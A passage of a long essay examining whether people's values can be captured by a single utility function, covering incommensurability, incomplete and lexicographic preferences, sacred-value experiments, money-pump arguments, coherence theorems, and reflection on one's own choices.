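The neural evidence would be more convincing if it showed that value signals behave like numbers. In a 2016 experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, monkeys saw pictures that promised 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and the researchers could identify the amount on offer from orbitofrontal activity with better-than-chance accuracy. But the activity might have distinguished the four outcomes without representing how much each was worth.

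Hayden and Niv propose showing a monkey two 0.05 pictures together for the first time. If the monkey's brain activity represents value, it should resemble the activity for a single 0.10 picture, but there is no reason to expect this if the activity only identifies outcomes. When they wrote, they knew of no one who had run this test.

Two helpings of juice may not be worth exactly twice as much to the monkey as one. After recording its response to the new pair, researchers should therefore use its choices to find the single amount it treats as equal to the pair, and check whether that amount produces similar activity. They should then repeat the test with unlike things, such as juice and rest, because a common currency must apply to more than juice.

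Hayden and Niv would also like to see a value signal stay the same when something changes an animal's preference without changing what the option is worth. Researchers can produce such a change to some extent by repeatedly drawing people's attention to an item, which makes them choose it more often. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes in these experiments. But a defender of the value signal can say that the item has become more valuable to the person, and Hayden and Niv admit that there is no independent measure of value to settle the dispute.

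Stimulation could further test whether the brain uses a single scale. If researchers could increase the signal for apple juice by the equivalent of one drop, the monkey that was indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple should become indifferent between the grape and two drops of apple. The same increase should be worth one drop of apple when the alternative is rest or the company of another monkey.

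## Whether all human values can be traded against one another

Even if the brain values juice and rest on one scale, a person may be unable or unwilling to compare a friendship with a salary. To have a single utility function, she must prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them (completeness). She must also be willing to trade the things she values against one another, accepting a small enough risk to one for a gain in another (continuity). People seem to violate both conditions.

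### Two careers and a pay rise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but Raz argued that they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary at the law firm would make law the better career, and Raz thought such a small raise wouldn't settle the matter.

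In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) calls this the small-improvement argument. It applies to preferences as well as to values. A woman who likes money gives law with the pay rise a higher utility than law without it. If u(law) = u(music), then u(law with the pay rise) > u(music), and she should prefer law with the pay rise to music. If she still has no preference between them, no single utility function fits her preferences. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

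Some philosophers reply that one career is better and she doesn't know which. This is plausible, since nobody can foresee twenty years in an orchestra, but it doesn't make her choices fit the model. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that law is worth 10 to her and music 6, or the reverse. Each career then has an expected utility of 8. A rise worth 1 lifts law to 9, so under the model she should take the law job despite her uncertainty.

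Others, including John Broome, attribute such cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether a career in law is better than one in music, and a small pay rise may not change that. This explanation requires few new assumptions, because everyone already accepts that words like "better" have borderline cases. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out true incomparability, but that argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

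Chang thinks the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Two things on a par are comparable, though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She asks us to compare Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity, and then to imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable to him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So we can work back up the series, one sculptor at a time, and conclude that Mozart is comparable to Michelangelo.

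This resembles the argument that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, which implies that a heap could have no grains. *Parity and Comparability* also objects to this part of Chang's case. But her view explains why choosing between law and music feels different from choosing between two identical coins. Someone who is indifferent between two options can pick at random without hesitation, and adding a penny to one option should settle the choice.

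### Several functions that must agree

Economists can describe such a person without deciding which philosopher is right. Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended his approach in 2004. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise the idea in one rule. The person has a set U of utility functions, and

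L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every function u in U.

If the functions disagree about two options, she can't rank them. If U contains only one function, she is an ordinary rational agent.

Two functions are enough for Raz's example. The first gives more weight to artistic satisfaction and the second to security:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 | 6 |
| Law | 6 | 10 |
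| Law with a £5,000 rise | 7 | 11 |

Both functions rank law with the rise above law without it, so she prefers the rise. The first function ranks music above law and the second ranks law above music, both before and after the rise. If every £5,000 adds 1 to law's score on each function, law overtakes music on the first only when the rise exceeds £20,000, and music overtakes law on the second only when the firm cuts its offer by more than £20,000. She has no preference between music and law at any salary between those two points, while someone with a single function would be indifferent at exactly one salary.

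The rule also gives an answer to a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide her career. Under plan X, heads means law and tails means music, with a £5,000 rise in either case. Under plan Y, heads means music and tails means law, with no rise. Hare thought she should choose X for the extra money. This is puzzling because she has no preference between the outcomes of X and Y whichever way the coin lands, which seems to imply that she should have no preference between the plans. The rule supports Hare's answer. If the rise also adds 1 to music, X has an expected utility of (7 + 11) ÷ 2 = 9 on both functions, and Y has 8 on both.

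The rule doesn't predict what she will do when her functions disagree. She may take the law job on Monday and on Tuesday regret not choosing music, and philosophers dispute whether a series of such choices could leave her worse off. An observer who assumes that she has one function will probably misread her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between things she can't compare will look irrational to an AI system that is learning her preferences, because she may reverse her choice when asked the same question again.

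### Values that always come first

A person can rank every pair of options without having a rate at which she would trade one value for another. Suppose a mother always prefers whatever is better for her son's health, however slightly, and considers money only when his health would be exactly the same. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words by the first letter and then by the second. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no utility function can represent them if both goods vary continuously.

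To see why, let health and money each range from 0 to 1, and suppose some utility function u did fit her preferences. At any given level of health, she prefers having all the money to having none, so u gives these two outcomes different values, with a gap between them. She also prefers having no money at a higher level of health to having all of it at a lower level. The gap for the higher level therefore lies entirely above the gap for the lower one, so no two gaps overlap.

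Each gap contains at least one fraction, such as 5/7. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a list, with a first, a second and so on, but they have proved that no list can include every number between 0 and 1. There are too many levels of health for each to have its own fraction, so the function u can't exist.

Scores can match the ranking of the renter who always took the cheapest flat and used size only to break ties. If rents are in whole pounds and every flat is smaller than 1,000 square metres, we can score each flat as its size divided by 1,000, minus its rent. A £1 difference in rent then outweighs any difference in size. But these scores fail when there is risk. Ten extra square metres add 0.01, while a 0.5% chance of paying £1 more subtracts only 0.005. Someone who maximised expected utility with these scores would accept that risk for the extra space, but a renter who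 really put price first would not.

To represent strict priority under risk, we have to replace the single number with a list of numbers. The mother compares her options by the expected value of the first number, which measures her son's health, and uses the second, which measures money, only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues propose such lists for AI systems that should put an instruction to shut down ahead of every task. It would be odd to describe a human being this way, because the mother would almost never take money into account. Almost everything she could do has some tiny effect on her son's health, so exact ties would hardly ever occur.

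Many people say that no amount of money could make up for losing a friend. They can mean this without giving friendship strict priority over money. Suppose losing a friend would cost a woman 10 units of utility, and more money always adds utility but never as much as 5 units in total. She will refuse any sum for the certain loss of her friend. But she will accept a 10% risk of losing him, which costs her 1 unit, for a sum that gives her 2. One utility function accounts for both choices, so her refusal to give up her friend for any sum is compatible with the rational-agent model.

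### Experiments on people who can't decide

A lack of preference is hard to observe because most experiments force people to choose. Someone who varies her answers may be unable to rank the options, or she may like a mix of them.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to distinguish incomplete preferences from a liking for randomising. Participants compared lotteries with known odds to a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn whose mix of colours they didn't know. They could also let chance decide between the two. About half made choices that fit neither expected utility nor several of its proposed alternatives. A second experiment tested whether this half would pay to let chance decide. People who like randomising should be willing to pay at least a little, but people who can't decide have no reason to. About half of this group behaved as if their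 preferences were incomplete, and a third as if they liked to randomise. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. So roughly a quarter of all participants seem to have been unable to rank the options.

In online experiments with more than 1,300 people, Nielsen and Rigotti offered bets on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could say that they preferred either bet, that they were indifferent, or that they didn't know. A computer program estimated their preferences from these answers and used the estimate to choose for them in a question they never saw. This gave them a reason to say they didn't know when any other answer would mislead the program.

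In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their tastes, such as how much risk they wanted to take, rather than of the odds. Among those who were sure of their beliefs about the odds, 36% still said at least once that they didn't know, compared with 43% of those who weren't sure. The share was the same among people who were told the exact probability.

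Participants violated transitivity far more often when they had to choose, and about a third of these violations involved pairs they couldn't rank or were indifferent between. At some point, 95% of participants preferred one bet when they were free to skip and the other when they were forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti read this as hidden incompleteness. Ordinary noise could produce many of the same reversals, so the 95% is much weaker evidence than the 39%.

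Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme didn't guarantee that honest answers earned the most, and that someone who wanted a coin toss had no way to tell the program. In their own experiment, participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each shape, participants also reported the known chances of winning at which they would prefer a half-and-half mix of that chance and a bet on the shape to the known chance alone.

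Suppose a woman reports a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. She then accepts an even mixture of the left-hand bet and a 54% lottery over the lottery alone, and does the same for the right-hand bet. If she could rank every option and liked mixtures, she should also accept an even mixture of these two mixtures over the lottery. But that gives her a quarter chance of each bet and a half chance of the lottery. Since exactly one of the bets wins, her total chance of winning is 25% + 27% = 52%, which is worse than 54%, so a liking for mixtures can't explain her answers. Halevy and colleagues found that many choices fitted expected utility, but those that didn't were often inconsistent with very general theories of complete preferences.

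These experiments show that some people lack a ranking even in simple problems, but not how common this is for careers or friendships, because every option was a chance of winning money. In the experiments with urns and shapes, the difficulty was in judging the odds. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the bets more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people said at least once that they didn't know. The proportion may be higher for options that involve different values, but nobody in these studies had to compare such options.

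### Trade-offs that make people angry

The woman choosing between law and music would like to compare them but can't, whereas some other comparisons offend people. Raz discussed someone who refuses an offer of a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. In his view, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of the relationship, and people who are willing to compare them are not capable of real companionship, though their lives may be good in other ways. He didn't think the person refuses because companionship is worth more than money, since people who choose money would then be acting against reason.

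In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) turned this idea into a prediction. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to trade against ordinary goods, and they call a trade-off taboo if it sets a sacred value against money. If comparing is itself the offence, people should condemn someone who thinks for a long time about a taboo trade-off, even if he makes the right decision.

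They gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital director. In one version he could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver, or spend the $1 million on equipment and salaries. In another he had a single liver and two dying boys. The story also said whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly, or struggled over it. Participants then rated their outrage on a scale from 1 to 7:

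| | Robert decides quickly | Robert decides after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chooses between two boys | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People were angrier with Robert when he thought for a long time before choosing Johnny's life over money than when he did so at once. When he had to choose between two lives, they respected him more for taking his time. People were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading about the choice between Johnny and the money, as if to make up for having considered it.

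Communities differ in which trade-offs they consider taboo. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, this one with politically active students, proposals to buy and sell things like votes, body organs and adoption rights outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly annoyed libertarians.

### Money that makes a deal worse

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with far more at stake than readers of a story about a hospital: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Respondents counted as moral absolutists if they rejected any compromise on an issue such as land or the right of return, however great the benefit to their people. This was true of 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than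 80% of the refugees.

Each person evaluated one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version of one deal shown to students, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem and get a state in the West Bank and Gaza. The second version added $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family for ten years. The third added no money, but Israel would formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

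Money made the deal more acceptable to opponents who weren't absolutists, but it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition among absolutists. The same happened when the benefit offered to settlers was a life of peace and prosperity, so the reaction wasn't specific to money. The symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, though it didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

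Strict priority can't explain these results. If the students ranked Jerusalem strictly above money, money should have made no difference, or made the deal slightly better. To fit a utility function to their reactions, we would have to count "giving up Jerusalem" and "selling Jerusalem" as different outcomes. This redescription is more convincing than most, because the students' anger supports it. It also predicts that the same money would cause less anger if it came from an unrelated aid programme.

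But Ginges and colleagues measured feelings and support for violence, not votes on a real treaty. They don't think sacred values are infinitely valuable, since people can weigh one sacred value against another.

### How absolute the refusals are

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) call values "protected" when people say they would not sacrifice them for any benefit. They doubted that people who say this have thought about it. In one experiment, they asked people to think of benefits that might justify acts they had ruled out, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. The share of these acts that people ruled out fell from 48% to 34%, but barely changed for acts they hadn't been asked to reconsider.

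Another experiment varied the risk. Forty-nine people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that would bring some benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. When the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat in the following shares of cases:

| Chance of harm | Participant had not ruled out the harm | Participant had said it was never acceptable |
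|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who had called a harm unacceptable were much stricter, but they too became more willing to accept it as the risk fell. Perhaps they treated a 1 in 10 million chance as zero. Baron and Leshner therefore ran another experiment in which the amount of harm also varied, from 1 instance to 125. Baron and Leshner, who call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held," found that the amount affected people's answers about these values as much as it affected their other answers.

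This goes a little too far. In the wheat experiment, people who had ruled out a harm still withheld approval in more than half of cases when its chance was 1 in 10 million, although in the further experiment they accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single instance more than half of the time. Accepting the risk need not have been inconsistent with ruling out the harm, since the woman who wouldn't give up her friend for any sum would accept a small risk of losing him. Baron and Leshner also used small samples and hypothetical questions, and they say their results don't bear on how people actually behave. But the results count against strict priority as a description of most protected values.

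*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine decision or as a tragic one. For example, if Robert's $1 million would otherwise pay for other children's operations, the choice is again between lives. A sacred value may therefore restrict how people describe a trade more than whether they make it.

Everyday choices, such as crossing a street to collect money, also seem to reveal rates of exchange. In Baron and Leshner's version of this example, the sum is $1,000. If the chance of being killed is 1 in 10 million, someone who crosses values her life at no more than $1,000 × 10 million = $10 billion, at least for risks of this size.

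People's choices may not reveal a consistent rate of exchange between two values. Suppose the same woman won't pay $50 for a smoke alarm that would lower her chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, which puts the value of her life below $5 million. Then she pays $200 for a helmet that lowers it by 1 in a million, which puts the value above $200 million. She may have misjudged the risks, or she may have no single rate, like the person whose utility functions rank law and music differently. Everyday choices show that people make trades, but the model also requires those trades to be consistent.

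### A ranking, a signal or a refusal to compare

A ranking with finite weights can explain why people refuse to sell a friend and still accept small risks to the friendship. It does not as easily explain why people blamed Robert for thinking too long before making the choice they wanted.

People may refuse to trade partly to show others what they are like. If a hospital director hesitates between saving a child and buying new equipment, others may infer that he might choose the equipment next time. A movement that accepts payment for its claim to Jerusalem shows that its other claims may have a price too, which invites further offers. This would explain why people accept tiny risks, such as crossing the street, since nobody will condemn them for it.

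Raz's explanation doesn't depend on an audience, but it fits well with the idea that refusing to compare signals loyalty. Someone who never works out how much money a friendship is worth to her can't discover that an offer exceeds that amount, so her refusal is good evidence of loyalty. The experiments on sacred values support this combination of explanations better than a strict ranking of values. People seem to follow a norm against certain comparisons, and they punish others who break it. It is less clear how far they follow the norm when they are alone, because Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge somebody else, and Ginges and colleagues asked them about deals that would affect their whole community.

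Experimenters could tell the three explanations apart by making people real offers. For example, they could fund the protection of a small plot of old forest, find people who say that no benefit would justify cutting it down, and offer them money to give up a 1%, 10% or 100% chance of saving it. Some participants would decide in public and others anonymously, and each would get the same offers several times.

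| If refusing to trade is | When nobody will find out | When she must answer repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking | She answers as she would in public | Her answers change at one price, or never |
| A signal to others | She accepts a lower price than in public | She is consistent in private |
| A refusal to compare | She avoids learning the price | Her answers vary over a wide range of prices |

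Even when anonymous, a person who cares about her self-image would still want to look good to herself. The experimenters could measure this by letting some participants choose whether to see the offer. Someone who would turn down any price loses nothing by looking, so a participant who pays not to see the offer probably suspects that she might accept it.

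## Whether reflection would give people a single utility function

Someone can accept that people's preferences sometimes contradict each other, and that people sometimes can't rank their options, and still think that careful reflection would give them a utility function. The usual argument is that contradictory preferences lead people to lose things they want, so anyone who noticed a contradiction would remove it.

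### The money pump

Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any option for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays £1 to swap it for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She has A again, but is £3 poorer and ready to pay for C again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes how a sensible person could come to have cyclic preferences. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes sweet coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

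The simple pump doesn't work on someone who looks ahead. If the woman knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can see that she would accept the last one and end up with A again. She would rather have C, so she stops after the first swap, having paid £1 for something she wanted. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers:

| Stage | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
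| 1 | She pays £1 and keeps A | She goes on to stage 2 |
| 2 | She swaps A for B | She goes on to stage 3 |
| 3 | She swaps A for C | She keeps A for nothing |

At stage 3 she would take C. Stage 2 is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes stage 1 a choice between B and paying £1 for A, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing three times, but she knows she wouldn't refuse. If her preferences stay the same however much she has lost, a longer series of offers can cost her over £1 million.

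She might reply that "A, after paying for what I could have had free" is a different outcome, which she likes less than B. Under Gustafsson's rule, which is much like the stricter rule for the last apple, two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He argues that such a preference isn't rational here.

Gustafsson finds these arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump, so the case is weaker against people who violate continuity, such as a mother who puts her son's health before any amount of money.

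A money pump also doesn't show the woman which preference to give up. If she reverses her preference for C over A, her ranking becomes A, B, C. If she reverses one of the others, it becomes B, C, A or C, A, B. Two people could therefore start with the same cycle, reflect equally well and end up with different utility functions.

### Remembering what one turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes a stronger claim, common in writing about AI, that theorems prove that anyone without a utility function is liable to lose out. Thornley points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Other theorems show that someone can lose money for certain by accepting a set of bets, but they concern her beliefs about probabilities, not her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that lose out, but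 it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money pumps also depend on assumptions about how people choose.

Thornley mainly attacks the argument for completeness, which can be illustrated with the woman discussed earlier, who can't rank law against music even when the law firm offers her a £5,000 rise. If she has the law job with the rise, she may swap it for music, since she has no preference between them. She may then swap music for law without the rise, since she has no preference between those either, and so give up £5,000 for nothing.

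She can avoid this by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down law with the rise, she won't take law without it, so she stays in music. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer law to music.

Thornley proves that the policy never forces her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the policy ruled out law and left only a clerk's job, which she likes less than law. Then law and the clerk's job would both be worse than law with the rise, and she would have foreseen this and kept the rise.

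But people looking for work don't know what offers are coming. Suppose she gives up law with the rise for music, and then the orchestra closes, leaving her to choose between law without the rise and the clerk's job. The policy forbids both because they are worse than the job she turned down. Thornley would blame the loss on her ignorance rather than her preferences. That is fair, but she still has to break the policy to earn a living.

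Another objection is that the policy makes her choice depend on options she no longer has. Two women with the same tastes could face the same two jobs, and one would be free to take either while the other would have to choose music because of an offer she declined last year. Gustafsson's arguments assume that only the options still open should matter, and he rejects the idea that a person can escape a money pump by sticking to a plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues instead that his argument seems to treat people as if they had no memory. Both sides have a point, because people do remember what they gave up, but remembering it doesn't make music any better than law.

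The policy also means that once she turns down law with a £15,000 rise, she will never accept law with a smaller one. This threshold comes from the order of the offers, but an observer who met her at that point might think she had a definite price for leaving music.

### A committee in one head

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, treats a person with incomplete preferences as a committee. For example, someone might refuse to swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom and also refuse to swap mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function can score each pizza above the other. But her behaviour makes sense if one part of her likes pepperoni, another likes mushrooms, and every swap needs the consent of both. Both parts would agree to swap either pizza for one with both toppings.

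Nobody can pump money out of such a committee, because it never accepts a swap that makes any member worse off. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The mathematics resembles the earlier rule for incomplete preferences, which requires several utility functions to agree. Wentworth adds that when they disagree, the person keeps what she has. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he recalls that he started from a question about financial markets, which nobody can easily exploit even though no single utility function describes them.

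His addition predicts a gap between the prices at which a person will buy and sell the same thing. Suppose one part of a woman values a set of highlighters at $3.70 and another part values it at $4.80. Both parts will agree to buy it for $3.70 or less, but both will agree to sell it only for $4.80 or more. In the highlighter experiment, non-owners who had watched a neutral film named an average price of $3.70, and owners who had watched it named $4.80. But prospect theory also predicts a gap, because it gives extra weight to losses.

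Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee, and bets that a full scan of a brain would reveal several negotiating parts. This is a guess, since his argument shows only that a committee could produce certain choices. People in conflict with themselves also don't always keep what they have. A smoker may throw away a packet in the evening and buy another the next morning. One reader of the essay compared such struggles to a tug-of-war between groups of subagents, which is quite different from a vote that has to be unanimous.

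A committee with vetoes can also miss good deals. Suppose one change would raise the first member's utility by 5 and lower the second's by 1, and another change would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the change that hurts it, neither gains anything. If they accept both changes, each gains 4. Members who expect many such cases therefore have reason to agree in advance to accept any change that raises the sum of their utilities. But a committee that always does this maximises a single function, the sum. Reflection might therefore unify a divided mind, if its parts can make a deal and keep it. The rate at which she traded art against security would then come from a bargain between her parts, and a different bargain would have given her a different utility function.

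### What people do when they see their own contradictions

Savage's first answers to Allais's questions violated independence. He later changed them and wrote that he had "corrected an error." Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react the same way.

In one experiment, 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six rules of consistent choice, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. They could have each rule applied to their choices or make the choices themselves. About 85% accepted each rule, while only about 10% accepted opposite rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A." The participants then chose between real lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it just as often as those who hadn't.

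Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each case in which they had broken a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing:

| Rule | Cases | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Contraction consistency | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
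| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

In the few remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.

So when people removed a contradiction, they usually kept the rule. Some of those who did nothing may just have been tired. In a version where making one's own choice cost $1, people left 33% of contradictions unchanged at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. But the result is much weaker for independence, which expected utility depends on. In an online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of cases and to fit its opposite in 31%. Those who did better on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%). If reflection led people towards the rational-agent model, the careful reasoners should have favoured independence.

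Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. Transitivity and contraction consistency were the only rules for which people revised their choices to fit the rule more often than to fit its opposite. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for contraction consistency, but the effect was smaller. People corrected 21% of their violations of the rule, compared with 7% of their violations of its opposite. Bayle and colleagues suggest that rules about mixtures of lotteries may be too complicated for people to recognise when they violate them. If so, the persistent violations don't show whether people would accept or reject independence.

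Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They left them out and let 237 people review all their relevant choices, not only the contradictory ones. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as these:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
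|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery 1** | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| **Lottery 2** | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance. One of the rules therefore requires people to choose Lottery 1. But someone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had €30, and she may prefer to avoid regretting her choice.

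Acceptance of the rules now ranged from about 40% to 83%. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional, meaning the person kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it in the end. The other 30% were mistakes that people corrected. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that made breaking the rules attractive, so the 70% figure may not hold in everyday life. But the results show that people who see a contradiction may still think they have a good reason for it.

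None of these experiments tested completeness, because participants always had to choose something. The evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that reflection makes people's rankings more consistent, but much less to the claim that it gives them a utility function.

### Which motives count as one's own

Reflection might work better if people first set aside the motives they don't regard as their own. In the early 2010s the writer Luke Muehlhauser tentatively suggested a way to do this, based on the habitual, Pavlovian and goal-directed systems that control behaviour. If people would disown what the first two systems make them do, we could ignore those and look for a utility function in the goal-directed one.

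This works well for the people who pressed a button when pressing cost them money, since they rarely pressed it once they understood the rules. It works less well for people who violate independence in written questions about imaginary prizes. They have no food to reach for and no habit to follow, so the contradiction probably arises when they think about the options, which suggests that the goal-directed system may not have a single utility function either.

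It also gets many of its aims from elsewhere. The woman on her way to the café can plan a route to a pastry, but she wants the pastry because she is hungry and likes sweet things. Without what hunger, fear and affection contribute to her goals, she might still plan well but have little to pursue.

Sometimes the motive that interrupts a plan is the better one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides he ought to report his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. Most readers favour the sympathy that stops him, though Muehlhauser's proposal seems to favour the plan. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses this case to argue that people can act for good reasons without recognising them as good.

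Muehlhauser could answer that Huck would endorse his sympathy if he reflected for longer. But then the test of Huck's real values would be what he would endorse, rather than which system moved him. If Byrnes is right that people mostly endorse what their friends would admire, those values would depend on who Huck's friends were while he reflected.

### When values change

Even a person who knew which values were her own might not keep them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that having a first child is a problem for ordinary rational choice. A woman can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't assign it a utility on that basis. Becoming a parent may also change what she cares about. Paul suggested that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

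Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to change their own values. A student might take a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music, which means little to her now. Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes stay the same and that she is investing in the skill of appreciation. Callard thinks this misses that the student has only a vague idea of why the music is worth loving and is working to understand it. If Callard is right, the student can't consult a finished utility function to decide whether to take the class, because the class is part of how she acquires one.

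Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) keeps the mathematics of utility and applies it to a person's selves at different times. Each self has a utility function, and she chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child:

| | Utility for her present self | Utility for the self she would become |
|---|---|---|
| **Having a child** | 4 | 9 |
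| **Not having a child** | 6 | 7 |

If her present self gets 30% of the weight, having a child scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5 and not having one scores 6.7. If her present self gets 70%, having a child scores 5.5 and not having one scores 6.3, so the ranking reverses.

The method also requires all of these numbers to be on the same scale. If we doubled every utility of the mother she would become, that mother would still make the same choices, but the score of 5.5 would rise to 8.2 and the answer would reverse again. Pettigrew defends comparisons between a person's selves, but these comparisons, like those between two people, need some basis other than choices between lotteries. The woman also has to decide how much weight to give each self, and she may decide differently at 20 and at 50.

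### Practices instead of final goals

*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay by Peli Grietzer in The Gradient, argues that rational people don't have final goals and instead act as part of practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes kinds of action, the habits and resources that support them, and standards for judging how well people do them. Grietzer begins with people but wants AI systems to reason this way too.

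Mathematics is the main example. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. Grietzer thinks it is artificial to ask whether an excellent proof is valuable in itself or as a means to later proofs, because mathematicians normally promote good mathematics by doing good mathematics. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly." It also applies to kindness, since a kind person wants there to be more kindness and tries to bring it about by kind means.

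This explains why a scientist committed to science tries to persuade people with good research. Her colleagues can then test her ideas, and science doesn't depend on her being right. If her only goal were to spread the truth, she might use bribery, propaganda or fraud if they worked.

A practice can sustain itself without being good. Revenge in a feud reliably leads to more revenge, and the families involved have standards for doing it well. Grietzer doesn't claim that a practice's tendency to promote itself fully defines excellence, so some further standard has to rule out the feud.

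Defenders of the rational-agent model can answer that a utility function can describe a practice. Grietzer gives one for kindness. It adds two scores, one for how kind an act is and a smaller one for how much kindness the person can expect from herself later. Suppose the first score goes up to 10 and the second up to 3. A nurse could spend the whole evening with a lonely patient, which scores 8 + 1 = 9. She could instead leave a little early to practise listening to difficult patients, which scores 7 + 3 = 10, so she leaves early. But she won't humiliate a patient to make herself a kinder nurse in future, because that scores at most 0 + 3 = 3.

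Grietzer accepts in a note that such reasoning can count as maximising expected utility, but calls the function "unnatural-looking" because it mixes acts with their results. This concession greatly weakens the claim that people have no goals. The function under which a woman kept her promise to her aunt also gave more weight to her own act than to its results. Grietzer's objection therefore applies to people who care only about results, and the rational-agent model doesn't require people to do so.

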